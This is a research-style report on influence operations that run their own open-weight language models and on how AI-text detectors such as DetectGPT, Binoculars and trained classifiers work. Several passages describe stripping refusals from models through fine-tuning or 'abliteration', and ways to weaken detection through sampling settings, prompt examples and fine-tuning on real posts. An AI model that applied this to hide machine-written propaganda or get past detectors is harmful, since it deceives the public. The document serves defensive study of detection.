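# Detecting AI-written text from influence operations that run their own open-weight models

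## Influence operations that run their own language models

An influence operation is an organized effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments and firms for hire run them, usually through fake social media accounts, news sites and experts. Writing used to be one of the larger costs, because people had to write the posts and articles, often in a foreign language, and produce enough of them to make a fake newspaper convincing. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, have made this writing cheap.

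Much of what the public knows about influence operations that use language models comes from the companies that sell access to the models. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It could do so because the operators typed their requests into its service. Other operators have started to download models and run them on their own computers, where the AI company can't see prompts, ban accounts or force a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) into the output. Anyone looking for their text has to rely on the text itself or on the accounts and websites that spread it.

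### Open-weight models and self-hosting

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. A separate program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one. What the model learned in training is stored in its *weights*, a very long list of numbers. The program that picks the tokens is not part of the weights, and this separation determines who can put a watermark on the text and who can leave it off.

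An *open-weight model* is a language model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, as are DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both from Chinese companies. OpenAI sells access to the models behind ChatGPT but does not release their weights. *Self-hosting* means running a model on hardware one controls, so that no AI company sees the prompts or the output. Llama 3 8B can run on a single high-end gaming graphics card, because its eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Ollama is free software that runs models on a local machine, and Open WebUI, also free, adds a chat page.

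Developers train these models in stages. The first stage produces a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text. If it is given a headline, it will write something like a news article, and if it is given a question, it may well write more questions. Further training on requests and good answers turns it into an *instruction-tuned model*, which responds to requests as an assistant. Developers usually also train the model at this stage to refuse some requests, such as planning a smear campaign.

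*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen texts. An operator could fine-tune a model on a few thousand posts by real partisans, and its style and opinions would drift toward theirs. Its word probabilities would shift too, which is a problem for any detector that relies on them. Hobbyists also use fine-tuning to remove refusals. Another method, "abliteration", edits the weights directly to suppress them. People publish the resulting "uncensored" models for download, so an operator who wants one doesn't have to train anything.

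### What an AI company sees, and stops seeing

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that shows what a model provider can see of an influence operation. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, along with memes accusing Takaichi of far-right connections. Another of the user's prompts described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that exposed the personal details of dissidents. Those words were the logo of a site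 that OpenAI had already tied in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation.

None of this required anyone to study prose style. The operator simply told the company what the operation was doing.

Besides reading prompts, a company can link accounts to each other. In another case from the same publication, OpenAI grouped a small set of accounts that wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, mostly during mainland business hours and through VPNs (services that hide where a user is), to draft emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The company can then ban the whole group, train its models to refuse such requests, and share its findings with the authorities or the public. Because it runs the program that picks the words, it can also add a watermark at that step.

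Nearly all of these measures stop working when the operator runs the model itself. The prompts stay on the operator's machine and there are no accounts to link or ban, so the company has no findings to share. Taking down the download page doesn't affect copies people already have. The software adds a *generation-time watermark* as it picks each word, so the operator now controls whether the text has one. Refusals are a partial exception because they are built into the weights, as are some watermarks that developers add before release. Both remain in downloaded copies until somebody removes them.

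Still, bans and refusals were not stopping these campaigns before. The refusal in October 2025 delayed the anti-Takaichi campaign by about two weeks at most. By the user's own account, the platforms did more damage by taking down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. The campaign failed regardless. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. So an AI company mainly gains knowledge from having an influence operator as a customer, and the loss of that knowledge is the main effect of self-hosting.

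### CopyCop

The best-documented self-hosting operation is Russian, and researchers call it CopyCop or Storm-1516. The fullest account of its models is *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, which the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future published in September 2025. Recorded Future counted at least 200 new fake websites since the start of the year, in addition to 94 aimed at the German election that it had reported in February, which brought the total for 2025 to over 300. Most posed as local news outlets in the United States, France, Canada or Norway. Some posed as political parties, and one cluster as a fact-checking organization that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had never used.

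The analysts judged it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. They also wrote that the GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers that run the language models. Recorded Future was relaying the Washington Post and the US Treasury on this point and did not trace the money itself.

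CopyCop uses its language model mostly to produce filler. Operators register sites in batches and fill them with articles from real news outlets that the model has rewritten. A site may publish only this filler for months before the operators use it to plant a fabricated story, which pro-Russian influencers then spread on social media. Recorded Future found that of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 were only republishing rewritten news. The planted stories likely come from the think tank or from Dougan. So a detector that correctly flags CopyCop's machine-written text will mostly flag ordinary news, and the fabricated stories that the sites exist to publish may be written by people.

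Outsiders infer that the model runs on the network's own servers from several pieces of evidence, some stronger than others. Nobody has published a look inside those servers.

Some of the evidence is model output left in published articles. On February 19, 2025, one of the fake American sites published an article that included a restatement of the operator's request (rewrite this, keep the details, format it as JSON), a statement that the model could not visit external websites, and an offer of a version based on a "knowledge cutoff of January 2023", the date at which the model's training text ends. Another leftover passage, reproduced by Recorded Future, included a statement that the supplied text was unclear and a request for more context. A third site ran an "exclusive" about a coming Russian strike on Ukraine that ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise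 summary". JSON is a format for passing structured data between programs, so the requests for it suggest that a script sends articles to a model and posts whatever it returns.

That is solid evidence that a language model rewrote the articles. It is no evidence at all of where the model ran, since a careless customer of a commercial service could publish exactly the same sort of thing. For that step, Recorded Future relied on other material:

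- In March 2025 a login page for Open WebUI appeared on a domain that the analysts tied to Dougan. They judged that the server behind that domain almost certainly hosts several of his personal projects, and it also hosted some of the CopyCop sites.
- In a French television interview Dougan showed a Python script on screen. It contained a function for restarting Ollama.
- Dougan said in a June 2025 interview with French media that he used his own models in place of commercial ones. At a roundtable in Moscow that January he had also talked about an "uncensored" version of Llama.

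Dougan's word alone would be weak evidence, because he has an obvious interest in looking clever and independent of the West. But the login page and the script fit what he said, and the Washington Post had already reported self-hosted servers. The analysts' judgment of "very likely" seems about right.

The evidence for which model CopyCop uses is weaker. Recorded Future started from Dougan's mention of an uncensored Llama and looked for a Llama model with a cutoff near January 2023. The closest had a cutoff of March 2023. The analysts then picked the two most popular uncensored versions on model-download sites, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. The dates differ by two months, and the analysts acknowledged that models often get their own cutoff wrong. Popularity is a reasonable basis for a guess, but it isn't evidence of what this particular server runs. The report also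 attributes the March 2023 cutoff to Llama 3.1 in one place, although both named variants are, going by their names, versions of the earlier Llama 3. The key findings describe CopyCop as "likely" using two models, while the detailed discussion describes it as "potentially" using one of them. An uncensored Llama with about 8 billion parameters is a good guess, but it should still be treated as a guess, particularly since a detector built on the wrong model may do worse than its designers expect.

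At the January 2025 roundtable, Dougan complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and called for training models from a Russian perspective. He also said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune Western models on them. These statements show an intention to fine-tune, but Recorded Future did not show that TASS handed over the articles, that Dougan trained anything on them, or that any CopyCop site published the output of such a model. If the analysts guessed right about the two variants, the network was using an unmodified download of a model that someone else had uncensored.

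The analysts also thought that self-hosting had a drawback for CopyCop, because uncensoring a model can damage its ability to follow instructions, which likely hampers the network's efforts to publish without exposing itself. The passages about failed JSON are consistent with this. A model that cannot reliably produce the requested format will sometimes produce a paragraph about the format instead, which the script then posts.

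Uncensoring the model is a plausible explanation for CopyCop's slips, but some probably got through because nobody read the articles before they were published. Recorded Future did not compare CopyCop's slips with those of an operation using a commercial model, so we can't tell how much the uncensoring, the model's small size and the lack of an editor each contributed. Operators can easily fix the problem with a few lines of code that hold back any article containing "knowledge cutoff" or "this rewrite". Leftover text is therefore excellent evidence when it appears, but only operators who haven't filtered it out will leave it behind.

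### GoLaxy and the Chinese police teams

China offers two more cases, and in both the evidence for self-hosting is thinner than for CopyCop.

GoLaxy is a Beijing data company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on a leak of its internal files, which run to 399 pages according to *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (The Online Citizen, 2026). The two Vanderbilt University researchers who found the files have since put them in a public archive. *The GoLaxy Documents* (Goldstein and Benson) describes them as showing how one company uses AI for large-scale influence operations. Defense One (2025) reported that, according to the researchers, GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan and has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, though nobody has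 publicly confirmed that the government controls it. Brett Goldstein said, according to SC Media, that the company uses DeepSeek and an in-house "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, to create fake profiles and push narratives that suit Beijing.

GoLaxy appears to self-host, though the evidence is not conclusive. An essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) described GoLaxy's public-facing AI platform as working with DeepSeek-R1 and with the supercomputers of Sugon, a Chinese company that funded GoLaxy in 2021. But "using DeepSeek" can mean running the downloaded weights or paying DeepSeek for access, and the public platform may not be the system that writes GoLaxy's propaganda. The difference hardly matters to an American AI company, which cannot see the activity in either case.

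*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), which draws on GoLaxy's files and its competitors' websites and procurement records, describes much less futuristic technology than the headlines did. GoLaxy belongs to a crowded industry that sells "public sentiment" monitoring to Chinese courts, hospitals, universities and police, and most of the business is domestic. Firms in this industry build models such as DeepSeek's R1 into their products or base their own models on them. But fully autonomous systems still seemed to be largely in testing, and most products depended on human operators. The fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. Ohlberg expects language models to matter mainly for propaganda in foreign languages, because staff who can write convincing English or Japanese are much scarcer than staff who can write Chinese.

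The other case is the police-linked ChatGPT user from October 2025. The status reports this person brought to ChatGPT covered much more than Takaichi. They described what the user called "cyber special operations", with 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, thousands of accounts, and AI used for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. Most of that AI appeared to be open-weight and locally deployed. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that recognizes objects in images. OpenAI could not independently confirm any of this, and teams that experimented with these models may not have used them in campaigns. However, its investigators found that the campaign material they located online did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

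These teams ran local models that no American company could monitor. Outsiders learned about the models because someone on the staff asked ChatGPT for help wording a memo.

### The operators who still use ChatGPT

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts, likely from China, that the company banned. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian operation that had been using ChatGPT.

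The Russian operators worked on Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so they came in through VPNs, as reported by Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They controlled a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, through an invented person, and hired real people in the region who seem to have had no idea whom they were working for. Those employees wrote much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but their main use for it was office work. In most cases, Bot Mutiny noted, OpenAI did not see them making campaign content at all; they were writing reports to a superior. (Those reports were not entirely honest either. The operators took credit for events they had nothing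 to do with.)

The Iranian operators relied more heavily on ChatGPT for text that the public would read. They used it to improve long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven fictitious journalists. As a result, roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles, according to Antoniuk. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, but hardly anyone noticed them.

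The Russian operators used ChatGPT even though they had good reasons to self-host, since OpenAI bars their country and publishes reports about people like them. This should surprise anyone who expected hostile states to abandon American AI services once good open-weight models were available. The operators presumably chose ChatGPT because it was good and convenient, and because they would only lose an account if they were caught.

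Many operations also mix their tools. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) summarized an earlier batch of OpenAI's cases, in which the operators typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out the work with other models. That may well mean a rival's commercial service as often as a private server. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. The accounts used ChatGPT to produce promotional material for the institute's website, but OpenAI's models had not generated the website's own content. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reported that some of that content looked like the work of a Slavic-language speaker and a machine translator. An AI company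 that catches an operation like this may see only the part that went through its own service.

An operation's choice of model also doesn't seem to make much difference to its reach. Researchers grade reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. OpenAI rated the Russian operation in Latin America at five, the first it had disrupted at that level. Recorded Future said CopyCop's stories routinely reached three and four, and had reached five before. In February 2026, OpenAI observed that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It thought the popularity of the posting account explained more of the difference than the use of AI did.

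Some operations have moved away from commercial services, but nobody knows how many. The 30 operations OpenAI reported are only the ones it could see. CopyCop's servers became known because its scripts published the model's refusal messages and its operator gave interviews, and a memo revealed the Chinese police teams' models. An operation that hosts its own model, checks its articles and gives no interviews would be missing from all of these accounts, and there could be several such operations or none.

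## How AI-text detectors decide, and what they must know about the model

When an operator runs its own model, outsiders may have only the published text to examine. AI-text detectors give a text a numerical score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. *Statistical detectors* compute the score from word probabilities, while *trained classifiers* learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Both work better when their builders know something about the *generating model*, the one that wrote the text, but a self-hosting operator has no reason to name it.

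### Word probabilities, perplexity and rank

*Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detecting text from closed commercial models, gives an example in which a language model predicts the next word from the single word "President". The model assigns a probability of 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald".

A statistical detector runs a finished text through a *measurement model*, which need not be the model that generated the text, and records how probable each word was given the words before it. Language models mostly produce probable words, while people choose words to say what they mean, including some improbable ones.

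To get one number for the whole text, the detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities. With n tokens, of which wᵢ is the i-th:

average log-likelihood = (1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The result is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. *Perplexity* is the exponential of minus the average log-likelihood, which expresses the same information on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a pick among ten equally likely words.

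Human and machine text can differ greatly in perplexity. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, ran human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with only 117 million parameters. The median perplexity was 44 for the human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. On a second set of questions, with answers from the open-weight model Mistral-7B, the medians were 40 and 18. Using larger models to measure perplexity made little difference.

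Some detectors use a word's rank in place of its probability. The most probable next word has rank 1, and the second most probable has rank 2. These detectors average the logarithm of each word's rank, so the difference between 1st and 5th counts for much more than the difference between 1,001st and 1,005th. A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text.

### True positives, false positives and AUROC

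The *true positive rate* is the share of machine-written texts that a detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random machine text gets a more machine-like score than a random human one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

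A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no machine text at a low false positive rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people write so formulaically that their texts score above every machine text, while everyone else's score below every machine text. The AUROC is 0.95, and on a test set split evenly between human and machine texts, the best threshold classifies 97.5% correctly. But a platform that tolerates only 1% false positives has to set its threshold within the formulaic writers' range of scores, which is above every machine text, so it catches none of them.

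Real detectors have a milder version of this problem. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) found that AUROC was often uncorrelated with the true positive rate at false positive rates below 1%. They argued for reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, and chose 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. This measure is more informative than AUROC for a platform with millions of users.

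### Comparing a text with its alternatives

Perplexity is a crude score because some subjects are simply more predictable than others. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, got around this by comparing each text with slightly altered copies of itself. Their method blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and a second language model, T5, fills the gaps. After about 100 such rewrites, the measurement model computes the log-probability of the original x and of each altered copy x̃:

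d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

The detector then divides d by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities and flags the text if the result is high.

The reasoning is that a model's own output tends to sit near a local peak of its probability function. The model generates wording to which it assigns high probability, so nearly any change makes the text less probable. A human text isn't at a peak, so changing it can raise or lower its probability. "Curvature" refers to the way the function curves downward on every side of a peak.

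Mitchell and colleagues tested the idea on news articles continued by five models with up to 20 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.83 for log-likelihood, 0.87 for log-rank and 0.97 for DetectGPT. These results used the generating model itself as the measurement model, and accuracy fell when the researchers substituted a different one.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how far DetectGPT's performance can fall when it doesn't have the model that wrote the text. DetectGPT averaged 0.96 when it measured each text with the model that wrote it, and 0.87 when it measured every text with one small open model, GPT-Neo 2.7B. On text from GPT-4, which nobody outside OpenAI could run, it scored 0.62.

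Bao and colleagues also replaced the slow rewriting step. Their method keeps the text fixed and, at each position, draws 10,000 alternatives for that one word from the model's probabilities. One pass through the model supplies everything needed, because the alternatives never become part of the context for later words. If μ is the mean log-probability of these samples and σ their standard deviation, the score is:

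curvature = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Machine texts typically score around 3 and human texts around 0. When the same model draws and scores the alternatives, the numerator is the text's log-likelihood plus the model's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities. A text therefore scores high if its words are more probable than those the model would typically produce at the same points. This version ran 340 times faster than DetectGPT, and its performance dropped less when the measurement model was not the one that generated the text. Its average AUROC was 0.99 with the generating model and 0.97 with a substitute.

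Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 89% of GPT-4's stories, but only with a false positive rate of up to 10%.

Self-hosting an open-weight model makes these methods easier to apply. They need the full list of probabilities at each position, and companies that sell access to a closed model often reveal only part of it or none. *Glimpse* estimates the missing part. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so the measurement model can have the same weights as the model that wrote the text. An investigator who correctly identified CopyCop's Llama model could score its articles under nearly ideal conditions.

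That advantage depends on guessing the model correctly and on the operator leaving it unaltered. The operator also controls how the software picks words. Mitchell and colleagues found that two common settings, which limit the choice to the most probable words, made text slightly easier to detect. Other settings can make detection harder. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, cite an experiment in which small changes to such settings severely reduced detectors' accuracy.

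### Binoculars

To illustrate the weakness of perplexity, Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The output had a higher perplexity than typical human text, because few texts use "capybara" and "astrophysicist" together. The words would have been predictable given the prompt, but a detector doesn't have the prompt.

Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related measurement models. By default these are Falcon-7B, a base model, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, its instruction-tuned version. Write pᵢ(v) for the probability that the base model gives to word v at position i, and qᵢ(v) for the instruction-tuned model's probability. The score is:

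B = [−(1/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ(wᵢ)] ÷ [−(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)]

The numerator of the ratio B is the log-perplexity of the actual text under the instruction-tuned model. The denominator, the log *cross-perplexity*, is the average value the numerator would have if the base model had picked each word. An odd subject leaves both models uncertain about what comes next, which raises both numbers, so the ratio changes less than either. Hans and colleagues flag a text when B is below 0.901, and the capybara passage scored 0.73.

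(Descriptions of the method differ in their labels. Hans and colleagues introduce the model that measures the text's perplexity as the "observer", while *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark that runs Binoculars on disaster-related social media posts, calls it the "performer".)

This toy example shows the arithmetic for the sentence "The bridge closed yesterday", with "The" already given. The probabilities are invented, and only three words are possible at each step.

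| Text so far | Possible next words | Instruction-tuned model (q) | Base model (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | bridge / road / ferry | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 |
| The bridge | closed / opened / sagged | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 |
| The bridge closed | yesterday / today / early | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 |

The words that appear have probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 under q. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.51 and −0.69, so the average log-likelihood is −0.63 and the perplexity is about 1.9. For the cross-perplexity, the first step gives 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.08, and the other two steps also give about 1.08. The Binoculars score is 0.63 / 1.08, or roughly 0.6, which is well inside the range for machine-written text.

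If the middle word is "sagged" instead and the other numbers stay the same, that word has probability 0.1 and log-probability −2.30. The average log-likelihood drops to −1.23 and the score rises to roughly 1.1, so the detector classifies the sentence as human, even though the model would also write "sagged" one time in ten.

Such accidents mostly cancel out in longer texts. Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on ChatGPT's output. Asking Llama 2 to write like a pirate lowered the true positive rate by only about one percentage point.

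Binoculars' failures are more relevant to influence operations. Hans and colleagues found that it missed much of the machine text in all four of the other languages they examined, including Bulgarian and Urdu, probably because the Falcon models are weak in those languages. This weakness may matter for detecting CopyCop, whose fake fact-checkers publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Binoculars also flags some texts that language models have memorized, including the US Constitution, which scores 0.76. And a substitute measurement model resembles some generating models more than others. Geng and Poibeau cite a benchmark in which Binoculars had an AUROC of at least 0.88 for several models but 0.55, barely better than guessing, for Anthropic's Claude.

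All statistical detectors also need a threshold, which must be set using human and machine texts similar to the ones under examination. Mitchell and colleagues found one value that worked reasonably well across four kinds of text, and Hans and colleagues used the same threshold in most of their tests. But a threshold set on news and essays may be unreliable for short posts full of slang and hashtags.

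### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier needs no measurement model. Its developers collect texts, label each one "human" or "machine", and train a neural network to predict the label. They usually start from an *encoder* such as RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters that converts a text into a list of numbers instead of writing more text. They add a small output layer and train the network on the labelled texts, adjusting its weights to reduce prediction errors. This is also fine-tuning, but of the detector rather than the generating model. For a new text, the network returns a score between 0 and 1, and the usual threshold is 0.5.

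Baidya and colleagues trained RoBERTa this way on about 37,000 human and ChatGPT answers. They first matched the answers by length, because ChatGPT's tend to be longer and the classifier could have learned to judge by length alone. On new answers from the same collection, RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.9994.

A classifier trained on human-written and AI-written text learns whatever separates the two. That may be a lasting trait of language models or a quirk of one model, subject or dataset. So the classifier needs training examples from models and genres similar to those of the text it will classify.

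Commercial detectors deal with this by using far more text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, started from a pool of about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that the pool would contain little AI text. For each human text in the training set, a language model writes a "mirror" with closely matching content, which stops the classifier from sorting texts by topic. Most of these pairs were so easy to classify that the classifier soon stopped learning from them. Pangram therefore runs a partly trained classifier over the whole pool, collects the human texts it wrongly flags as AI-written, adds them and their mirrors to the training set, and trains again.

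Adam (2026), in *GPTZero*, describes a competing product whose developers run automated attacks on it, including paraphrasing, to make it more robust. Both companies keep changing their detectors. GPTZero's *AI Detection* makes the fair criticism that researchers often test a commercial detector without stating the version, so their results may describe software no longer in use.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska, 2026) describes the largest open effort to detect AI-written text. Its corpus contains 1 billion tokens of human writing, from blogs to tweets, and 1.9 billion tokens from 21 language models, 20 of which run locally. The best classifier labelled up to 99.6% of tokens correctly. But the test texts came from the same 21 models and ten collections of writing as the rest of the corpus, and an operator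 could use a different model.

Another method is to ask a chatbot whether a machine wrote a text. Baidya and colleagues tried this with models up to GPT-4o-mini, which reached an AUROC of 0.91 at best. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters did little better than guessing. Giving the models labelled examples in the prompt mostly made them worse. Today's best models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and may do better, but a classifier built for the job is much cheaper to run on millions of posts.

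### Why short posts give weak scores

In the bridge example, a single word made the difference between a machine sentence and a human one. A statistical score is an average over words. If the words' deviations are roughly independent, the noise in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so a 25-word post has four times as much noise as a 400-word article. The scores of short human and machine posts therefore overlap more, and a threshold strict enough to avoid wrongly flagging human authors misses most machine posts.

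When Bao and colleagues cut stories to different lengths, Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy rose steadily with the number of words. Short posts can also be hard for trained classifiers, because they may not contain any of the patterns the classifiers learned. But in the same experiment, the trained classifiers became less accurate on GPT-4's stories as the length increased.

Small software details also matter more for short posts. *CrisisFake*'s version of Binoculars averages the cross-perplexity over every token, including special markers that the software adds, but averages the perplexity only over the tokens it scores. A few extra positions hardly affect an article's score, but they can shift the score of a twenty-token post.

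Many published results don't cover posts of this length. Emi and Spero discarded machine texts under 50 words from their main benchmark, but Gromadzki and colleagues' corpus of human and machine tweets averages about 26 words per tweet. CopyCop's rewritten news articles are therefore much easier to detect than the batches of comments that other operations post under real news stories.

### Generating models and genres outside the training data

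For self-hosted models, the crucial test of a detector is text from a model its developers never used. Baidya and colleagues trained five classifiers only on ChatGPT's answers, then tested them on answers from five open-weight models. The questions came from HC3, which also supplied the training data, and ELI5, a set drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table below shows selected results. The last column gives the share of human answers that a classifier wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the machine answers.

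| Classifier | Generating model | Questions | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Llama-3.1-8B | HC3 | 0.993 | 3% |
| BERT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | HC3 | 0.917 | 34% |
| ELECTRA | Llama-3.1-8B | ELI5 | 0.951 | 13% |
| RoBERTa | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ELI5 | 0.858 | 41% |

So a detector does not necessarily fail on text from a new model. RoBERTa stayed above 0.97 for all five models on familiar questions, perhaps because instruction-tuned models write in many of the same ways. The second row shows the AUROC problem, since 0.917 seems like a good score even though the detector wrongly flagged a third of human authors.

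Detection worsened more when the dataset changed than when the model did. DeBERTa, another encoder, had an AUROC of 0.92 on HC3 questions when Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the answers, but only between 0.50 and 0.61 on ELI5, whichever of the five models wrote them. This is odd, because about 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5's. DeBERTa must have learned something about how HC3's compilers collected or formatted their texts. A platform's posts would differ from HC3 far more than ELI5 does.

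Thresholds also transfer badly to new sources, even when a detector still ranks most machine texts above human ones. On ELI5 answers from Mistral-7B, DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.876 but an accuracy of only 57%, where guessing would give 50%. It scored nearly every machine text close to 1, so the accuracy implies that it also flagged about 85% of the human ones. RoBERTa did better, with an AUROC of 0.974, but its accuracy of 80% implies a false-positive rate of around 40%. A new threshold would fix much of this, but setting one requires labelled texts from the new source. Plain GPT-2 perplexity, which needs no training on labelled texts, had an AUROC of about 0.91 on both datasets, lower than RoBERTa's on each.

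In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) used seven open-weight models, four kinds of text and six styles of prompt, varying one condition at a time. They trained a separate classifier for every combination, and each was nearly perfect when tested on the combination it was trained on. Accuracy fell to as low as 57% when classifiers trained on scientific abstracts were tested on news articles, although those trained on product reviews or question-and-answer texts did better on news. Classifiers trained on output from Qwen or Solar, a Korean model, did poorly on Llama's output.

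The prompt mattered most when it contained three human-written examples. Accuracy dropped to between 80% and 89% when the classifier was trained on texts generated from these prompts and tested on texts from another style of prompt, or the reverse. An operator can cause this drop with almost no effort by pasting a few real posts into each request.

Xia and colleagues also measured 80 features of the texts, such as verb tenses and pronouns, to find the cause. Past-tense verbs correlated moderately with DeBERTa's success on new models, and other features mattered in particular combinations. But no feature explained the failures in general, and no short list of telltale words would be reliable everywhere.

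Pangram reports much better results for its own classifier. Emi and Spero tested it on 1,300 texts from each of seven open-weight models that were not in its training data, and it caught at least 99.6% at a false positive rate of 1%. For Llama 3, it caught 99.97%. These are a company's 2024 tests of its own product, and the machine texts in its main benchmark came from plain requests, such as one for an essay with a given title. Still, the gap between Pangram and the academic classifiers is too large to dismiss. The academic classifiers were usually trained on one kind of text from one model, while Pangram's was trained on a deliberately difficult selection from millions of texts. Narrow training data therefore probably explains much of the poor generalization in the benchmarks.

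The models in these tests are not the newest, but they include some that operators are known to have tried. Xia and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the Chinese police teams reported experimenting with Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. But nearly all the tests used the developer's own instruction-tuned version, whereas CopyCop probably runs an uncensored one.

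## What fine-tuning does to detection

An operator who runs an open-weight model can also fine-tune it on real people's posts, so that its output reads more like theirs. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) is a large test of how this affects detection on social media. The researchers work at the National Research Council Canada, and Canada's Department of National Defence funded the project.

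The researchers studied astroturfing, which means faking widespread support for a cause or opposition to it. Astroturfed posts can consist entirely of opinions, so fact-checkers may have nothing to refute. The researchers imagined a moderately skilled operator with a view to push, who fine-tunes a model to sound like ordinary users and keeps it private. This operator does nothing specifically to fool detectors.

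### How the researchers made the posts

Dawkins and colleagues took 11,000 English tweets from existing collections, 1,000 on each of 11 topics: abortion, Brexit, climate change, COVID-19, data privacy, feminism, MAGA, #MeToo, refugees and migrants, the war in Ukraine, and the Women's March. They used only tweets from before March 2022 to exclude machine-written ones. They then generated posts on the same topics with four language models. Two of these, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B, are open-weight. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are OpenAI models that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. An operator who did the same would give OpenAI the training texts and every later prompt, so only the Llama half of the experiment applies directly to self-hosting.

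Each model had two fine-tuned versions, one trained on 800 tweets about random subjects and one on 2,000. Training took between ten minutes and about three hours and cost between 3 cents and $26, though no Llama version cost more than 30 cents. Across all models and prompts, the researchers collected 505,159 machine-written posts.

They call the four original models "base" models, which can mislead because all four are instruction-tuned. "Untuned" is a safer word for a model that has not had the extra training on tweets.

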